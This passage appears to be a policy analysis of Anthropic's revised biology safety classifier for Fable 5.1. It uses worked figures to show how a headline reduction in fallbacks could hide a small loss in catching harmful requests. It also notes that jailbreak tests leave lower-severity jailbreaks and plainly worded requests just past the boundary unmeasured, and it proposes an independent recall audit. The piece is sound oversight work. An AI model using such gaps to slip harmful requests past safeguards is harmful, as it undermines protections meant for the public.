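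Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That rules out a large drop in detection, but there could still be a smaller one. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, ten of them on harmful requests, and the new one causes 150 but catches only eight of those ten. A fifth of the harmful requests that the old classifier stopped would now get through, but catching them would raise the total only to 152. Anthropic would report a reduction of about 85% in both cases.

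Adversarial tests of Fable 5.1 offer some reassurance. Two outside organisations tested its cybersecurity safeguards, the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's scale, so this result does not rule out a jailbreak one level below. Jailbreak tests also do not measure how many plainly worded requests just beyond the new boundary get through.

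Anthropic could compare the old and new classifiers directly by running the same 1,000 harmful requests, kept out of the training data, through both. If recall had fallen from 99% to 97%, misses would rise from about 10 to about 30, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Publishing the requests would help attackers, but the company could give them to the AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, which could report how many each classifier missed without revealing which ones.
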